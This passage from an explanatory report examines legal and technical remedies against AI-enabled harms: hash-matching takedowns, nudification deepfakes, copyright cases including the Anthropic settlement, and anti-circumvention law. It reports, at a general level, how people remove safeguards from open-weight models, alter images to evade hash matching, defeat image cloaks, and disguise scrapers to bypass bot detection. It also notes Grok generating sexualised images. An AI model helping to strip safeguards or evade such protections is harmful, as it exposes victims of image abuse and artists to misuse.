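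The tool helps only on platforms that check its list, and British regulation now pushes them to do so. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes have recommended hash matching for services at risk, and a company that doesn't use it must show that its own methods are equally effective. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), the regulator has contacted 25 high-risk services. Several are now adopting StopNCII, and Ofcom has opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites. Several other services have blocked UK visitors, which keeps the pictures from most British viewers but leaves them online for everyone else.

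Few public figures measure what the system achieves. Microsoft said in 2024 that its search engine, Bing, had acted on 268,899 images during a trial of StopNCII's database, but that figure doesn't measure what share of the copies Bing missed or how many people the trial helped. Ofcom (2026) cites SWGfL research suggesting that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year.

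Hash matching is also weak against AI-generated fakes. The victim needs a copy of a fake to calculate its hash, and somebody who can generate one fake can generate 50 more, each with a different hash. An abuser can also crop or distort a picture until a platform accepts it. Hashes therefore have the same weakness as cloaks, because the abuser acts second and can adapt to the defence. StopNCII also doesn't accept images of people under 18. The girls in Pennsylvania would have had to use a similar American service for minors, which is called Take It Down but is separate from the act of the same name.

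### False notices and wrongful removals

A fast removal procedure can also remove lawful pictures. Somebody might use it against a news photograph, a piece of satire or a rival's consensual adult content. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform risks a fine if it ignores a valid request, but the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Suppose that keeping a post is worth b dollars to the platform and p is the chance that the request is valid. If the FTC punished every failure, the platform would save money by removing the post whenever

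p × 53,088 > b.

A platform would therefore remove a post worth $5 if there were more than about one chance in 10,000 that the request was valid. Even if the FTC punished only one failure in 100, the platform would remove the post if that chance were above about 1%. Careful checking also costs money, which makes automatic removal even more attractive.

The act doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal and sets no specific penalty for false requests. The DSA handles this better by requiring platforms to give reasons for a removal, let the person who posted the picture challenge it, and stop processing notices from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones. Under Ofcom's approach to hash matching, a match is meant to lead the service to decide whether the image is illegal. That check matters because StopNCII never sees the pictures, so somebody could submit the hash of an innocent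 one.

It is reasonable for platforms to remove reported images first and hear appeals afterwards, even though some notices may be false, as long as the appeal is real and people who knowingly lie face a penalty. If a platform takes down a satirical picture by mistake, it can restore the picture a few days later, but it can't undo classmates seeing a fake nude while the victim waits for a decision.

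### Private chats and home computers

Many fakes circulate in private messages, where a platform duty is harder to apply. Ofcom considers instant messaging particularly high-risk, but the Online Safety Act doesn't allow Ofcom's codes to recommend automated scanning of privately shared content. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the people in a conversation can read the messages, so the company can't compare the pictures with a list of hashes on its servers. It could put the comparison software on everyone's phone, but this would check every customer's private pictures, and a government could later add other material to the list.

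A member of the group can still report the picture. The victim often depends on a classmate who is willing to report it, or at least to tell her it exists.

Open-weight models are a different problem because people can remove their safeguards and run them at home, without paying or needing an app store or a company that could refuse. Mantzarlis also found that at least two nudification sites were sending photos to a model they labelled Qwen, which Alibaba releases openly. A regulator may be able to close those sites, but it can't remove copies of the model from people's computers.

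The EU ban allows developers to build models that are technically capable of producing nudity, but it requires safeguards that are reasonable for each system and the way it is released. Before the law passed, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital rights group, warned that a ban could be too strict on open-source developers who take proper precautions. But if the law requires little of open-source developers, they may release models with weak safeguards that people can easily remove, and they can't add better ones to copies already in circulation.

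The AI Act also doesn't normally apply to people who use a system for purely personal purposes, so a boy who makes a fake at home would be a matter for criminal law. A cloak such as VETO could be most useful here, because there may be no company to enforce a duty against. However, ordinary compression defeats VETO's standard version.

Victims still have to find the pictures. A removal request under the Take It Down Act must identify the image, and a victim needs a copy of it to use StopNCII. Friends may tell her about one post, but to find the others she might have to upload a photo of her face to a search service like PimEyes. A strict consent rule for face data would restrict such services, unless it made an exception for people who prove their identity and agree to the search. Even then, the service would need to scan other people's faces to find hers.

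## Liability and compensation

A liability rule makes whoever caused the harm compensate the victim, whereas a regulator's fine normally goes to the state and a takedown removes a picture without paying the person in it. Model builders may also take more care if they could have to pay damages.

### When the threat of a lawsuit works

Let G be what a builder gains by copying works without permission, such as the licence fees it saves. Let p be the chance that a court holds the builder liable, and D the damages it would then owe. A builder that cares only about money takes care when

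p × D > G.

Suppose a company copies 500,000 works, damages are $3,000 a work, and the chance of liability is 10%. Its expected cost is

0.10 × $3,000 × 500,000 = $150 million.

The company would buy licences if they cost $100 million in total, but not if they cost $200 million.

The real figure is often much lower. If the company hides its training data, few owners can prove that it copied their work, and p might fall to 2%, which would reduce the expected cost to $30 million. Many owners also won't sue over $3,000, because a lawyer would cost more. If owners claim for only a tenth of the works, the expected cost falls to $3 million. A company can't pay more than it has, so a start-up with $20 million in assets would face an expected cost of $400,000.

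Higher damages can make up for a low chance of being caught. If that chance is 2%, damages of $15,000 a work would bring the expected cost back to $150 million if every owner claimed. But they would not deter the start-up any further, because it would already lose everything.

### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, and it can be cheaper because courts act only after somebody has suffered harm. Regulation is better when those responsible couldn't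 pay or would probably never be sued.

| Consideration | Illustrator | Person in a face index | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The builder, who knows what it copied | The danger is obvious to a regulator too | The toolmaker, who can see what customers request |
| Could the defendant pay? | A large company could; a lone imitator probably couldn't | Clearview couldn't pay everyone | Classmates rarely could; a school or large AI company might |
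| Would the victim sue? | Only if she can prove copying | Probably not, since she may not know about the index | Quite possibly, if she can identify those responsible |
| Which system costs less to run? | A class action or collective licence costs less than separate lawsuits | One ban costs less than millions of claims | Rules for toolmakers cost less than a lawsuit over every fake |

The face index is the clearest case for regulation, even in places like Illinois where the law sets fixed damages. The student needs both regulation and liability, since a rule can stop a tool from producing fakes and a lawsuit can pay for her therapy or a change of school. Shavell's test is about reducing risk, so it leaves out what that money is worth to the victim.

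*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and some of those who cause harm escape lawsuits or can't pay.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit over books that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers filed in 2024 against Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's main defence was *fair use*, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market.

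In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its AI models was fair use, as was its scanning of printed books it had bought. He ruled that downloading millions of books from pirate websites and keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies before they went to trial.

Under the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a book qualified for payment only if it was in the pirate collections Anthropic downloaded, had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier (ASIN), and was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to take place either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These criteria covered 482,460 works.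 Owners of unregistered books get nothing from the settlement fund, but they can still sue.

The Anthropic copyright settlement pays about $3,000 a work before fees and costs, four times the usual legal minimum of $750, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026, and the court gave final approval on 20 July. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November. The rest will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

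The settlement shows how a class action can make small claims worth pursuing. The lawyers valued their work at about $27 million, or $56 per book. For an author suing alone, the $750 minimum would not have covered an hour and a half of work by the cheapest of those lawyers.

The Anthropic settlement is weaker evidence that liability deters unauthorised training. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the payments as compensation for using pirated copies to train Claude. However, the District Court records Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released language models was trained on those copies. The ruling that led to the settlement penalised the piracy but allowed the training, so another company could avoid this kind of claim by buying one copy of each book.

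The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement* reports that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but that the judge rejected requests to make the company delete models or set up a licensing scheme. Class members can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal sets no precedent for other companies.

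### American judges disagree about market harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case brought by 13 authors. Meta won because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria thought better-prepared plaintiffs would often win, because a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones even if it never reproduces a sentence. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing authors.

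This disagreement matters a lot to illustrators because an imitation can take a commission from an artist without copying any particular picture. Chhabria's approach would count that loss, while Alsup's would not. But even under Chhabria's approach, the artist would need evidence such as falling sales or clients who switched to a generator, not just expected losses like those in the Glaze survey.

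In February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that a start-up's use of a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool was not fair use. The tool competed directly with the source of its training data and was not generative, so the decision may not apply to image generators. An appeal court heard arguments in December 2025.

### Munich and London

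European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025, a Munich court found in GEMA's case against OpenAI that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. It held that the lyrics were present in the model's parameters, which made the model an unlawful copy. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI has appealed.

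A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on what remained of Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had already dropped its claim about training but still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. Justice Joanna Smith disagreed because the model doesn't store the photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over early versions that sometimes produced its watermark. In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

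The evidence partly explains why the cases ended differently. GEMA could show that the model produced recognisable lyrics, whereas Getty's copyright argument did not depend on the model storing its pictures.

| Case | Main result | Use to an illustrator whose style is imitated |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training was lawful, but keeping pirated copies was not | Little, unless the company pirated her work |
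| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Meta won for lack of evidence | An argument about lost sales, if she can prove them |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | Memorised lyrics counted as copies | Helps if the model reproduces a particular picture |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI* | The model was not an infringing copy | Little, unless the output includes her trade mark |

None of these rulings gives an artist ownership of a style. When people used ChatGPT in March 2025 to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, legal analysts thought even this famous Japanese animation company could do little about it, according to the University of Cambridge. OpenAI then announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists, which helped those artists without giving them a right they could enforce.

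An artist may have a better claim if somebody uses her name. In August 2024 a California judge let a group of artists continue a copyright case against Stability AI, Midjourney and others. He also let them argue that Midjourney had falsely implied their endorsement by publishing a list of artists whose styles its generator could imitate. Similar reasoning might apply to the imitation New Yorker cartoons that ChatGPT generated with real cartoonists' names as signatures.

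Hollie Mengert would probably have gained little from suing a student in another country who had given his model away. He renamed it without a lawsuit. To claim fixed damages and legal fees under US law, a copyright owner also normally has to register the work before the copying starts.

### Sexual deepfakes

The families in Pennsylvania don't need copyright, because their claims concern the harm the images caused the girls. Under a 2022 federal law, people can sue anyone who shares their intimate images without consent, for either $150,000 or their actual loss. Congress wrote the law with real images in mind, so it is unclear whether it covers AI fakes.

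The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly make, share or solicit sexual deepfakes of them. They could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could also ask to use a pseudonym, since a public lawsuit can draw attention to the pictures. The US Senate passed the bill without objection in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok. It had also passed a version in 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. The current bill will lapse unless the House passes it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

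Children may already have a stronger claim. Another federal law lets victims of child sexual abuse material recover $150,000 or their actual loss, and the legal definition of that material includes pictures altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct. A fake that shows only nudity may not meet that definition.

A right to $150,000 isn't worth much against a teenager with no money, and household insurance usually excludes deliberate harm. The toolmaker may have more money but be harder to sue. In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the operator of the nudification app ClothOff, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. The "John Doe" companies in the Pennsylvania complaint are also hard to sue.

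Suing a large AI company avoids both difficulties. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images of her that Grok had produced. Section 230, an American law, protects online services from most liability for content provided by other people. Companies can argue that it covers them because users create the fakes by typing instructions, while victims can reply that the company's own model generates the images. If courts accept the victims' argument, a few successful lawsuits could lead a company to change a tool that millions of people use.

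### Voices and likenesses

Many American states let people sue over commercial use of their name, face or voice, whereas copyright protects a recording but not the voice itself. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, say the AI company Lovo cloned their voices from recordings they had sold for other purposes. In July 2025 a New York judge dismissed most of their copyright and trade mark claims but let the actors continue suing under state laws on the use of a person's voice and on deceptive business practices.

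State laws vary widely. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is unusually broad because it also covers companies whose tools are mainly for copying an identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. It would require platforms to remove replicas when notified and would make exceptions for uses such as news and satire.

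The bill would help an actor whose voice somebody cloned for an advertisement. It would do less for someone whose parents lost money to an anonymous scammer abroad, and nothing for an illustrator whose drawing style was copied, because a style is neither a voice nor a likeness.

### When it is illegal to get past a barrier

Anti-circumvention law could make up for the fact that technical tools can be broken, because anyone who breaks them may owe large damages. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

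Robots.txt does not qualify as an access control, at least in the main ruling on AI crawlers so far. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's GPTBot had copied its articles despite being disallowed. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) dismissed that claim and compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". A password controls access because visitors must supply it to get in, but a crawler can ignore robots.txt. NoAI tags would probably fail for the same reason, although a machine-readable opt-out can have legal force in the EU.

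Blocking has done better. SerpApi sells Google search results, which it collects by disguising its software as ordinary visitors to get past SearchGuard, Google's bot-detection system. Reddit sued because the results contain its users' posts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court accepted SearchGuard as an access control even though people can read the same results freely. The judge compared it to a door that uses face recognition to admit only a home's residents.

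Google's lawsuit against SerpApi has failed twice. The judge agreed that disguising browsers and solving CAPTCHAs can count as circumvention. But ordinary search results are not copyrighted works, and Google had not shown that the owners of the copyrighted material in them had authorised SearchGuard. Reddit got further because it described specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection. The judge dismissed Google's remaining claim in November 2026 and gave the company until the end of the month to try again.

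An artist on ArtStation may be in a better position than Google. Her pictures are copyrighted works, and the site's terms could state that artists authorise it to block AI crawlers on their behalf. A company whose scraper posed as a human visitor could then owe her at least $200 for each act of circumvention. She might win even if training on the pictures was fair use, because the claim concerns how the company gained access to them. But American courts disagree about this, and some require the circumvention to be connected to copyright infringement.

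Another obstacle is that a measure may not count as effective if it restricts one way in but leaves another wide open, as Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* explains. A scraper might argue that a site's protection is ineffective because the site admits some bots or shows the same picture on an unprotected page. The favourable rulings also came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. More than 20 lawsuits over automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data were under way by May 2026. In one, against the chip company Nvidia, the judge questioned whether the dispute was really about copyright, as Miller (2026) reported.

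The law could also become too powerful. SerpApi multiplied the $200 minimum by Google's estimate of how many automated searches SerpApi had run, and got $7.06 trillion. The threat of such large damages could protect artists from mass scraping, but a dominant search company could also use it to keep competitors away from public information.

### Could a cloak count as a barrier?

Glaze's developers have said that removing a cloak may be illegal. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) suggest that applying Glaze probably counts as both an explicit opt-out and a measure to control access. They say it is an open question whether Section 1201 applies.

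The access argument looks weak. Anyone can open, view and copy a cloaked picture without removing the cloak, so the cloak does not seem to control access.

A separate part of Section 1201 covers measures that restrict copying and other acts reserved to the copyright owner. An artist could argue that a cloak limits unauthorised adaptations of her work, but if it only prevents imitation of her style, it protects something copyright doesn't cover. Even winning that argument would not let her sue an imitator for removing the cloak from her pictures. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains that the law bans supplying tools for defeating copy controls, but not using them.

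She would therefore have to sue whoever supplied the purifier. The supplier of a general-purpose AI upscaler would probably be safe, because the tool's main purpose is to enlarge pictures. The supplier of a program built specifically to remove Glaze would be at greater risk. Researchers who publish such a program to show that a cloak doesn't work might also be at risk, and artists need that research to know what protection they have.

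European law may protect cloaks better. The EU's 2001 copyright directive protects measures that restrict acts the owner hasn't authorised, such as encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work". It also covers the act of circumvention, so an imitator who knowingly removed a cloak from a picture could be liable. The artist would still have to show that the cloak was an "effective" measure. It need not be unbreakable, but it must achieve its protective purpose, which would be hard to prove for a version that ordinary upscaling software defeats.
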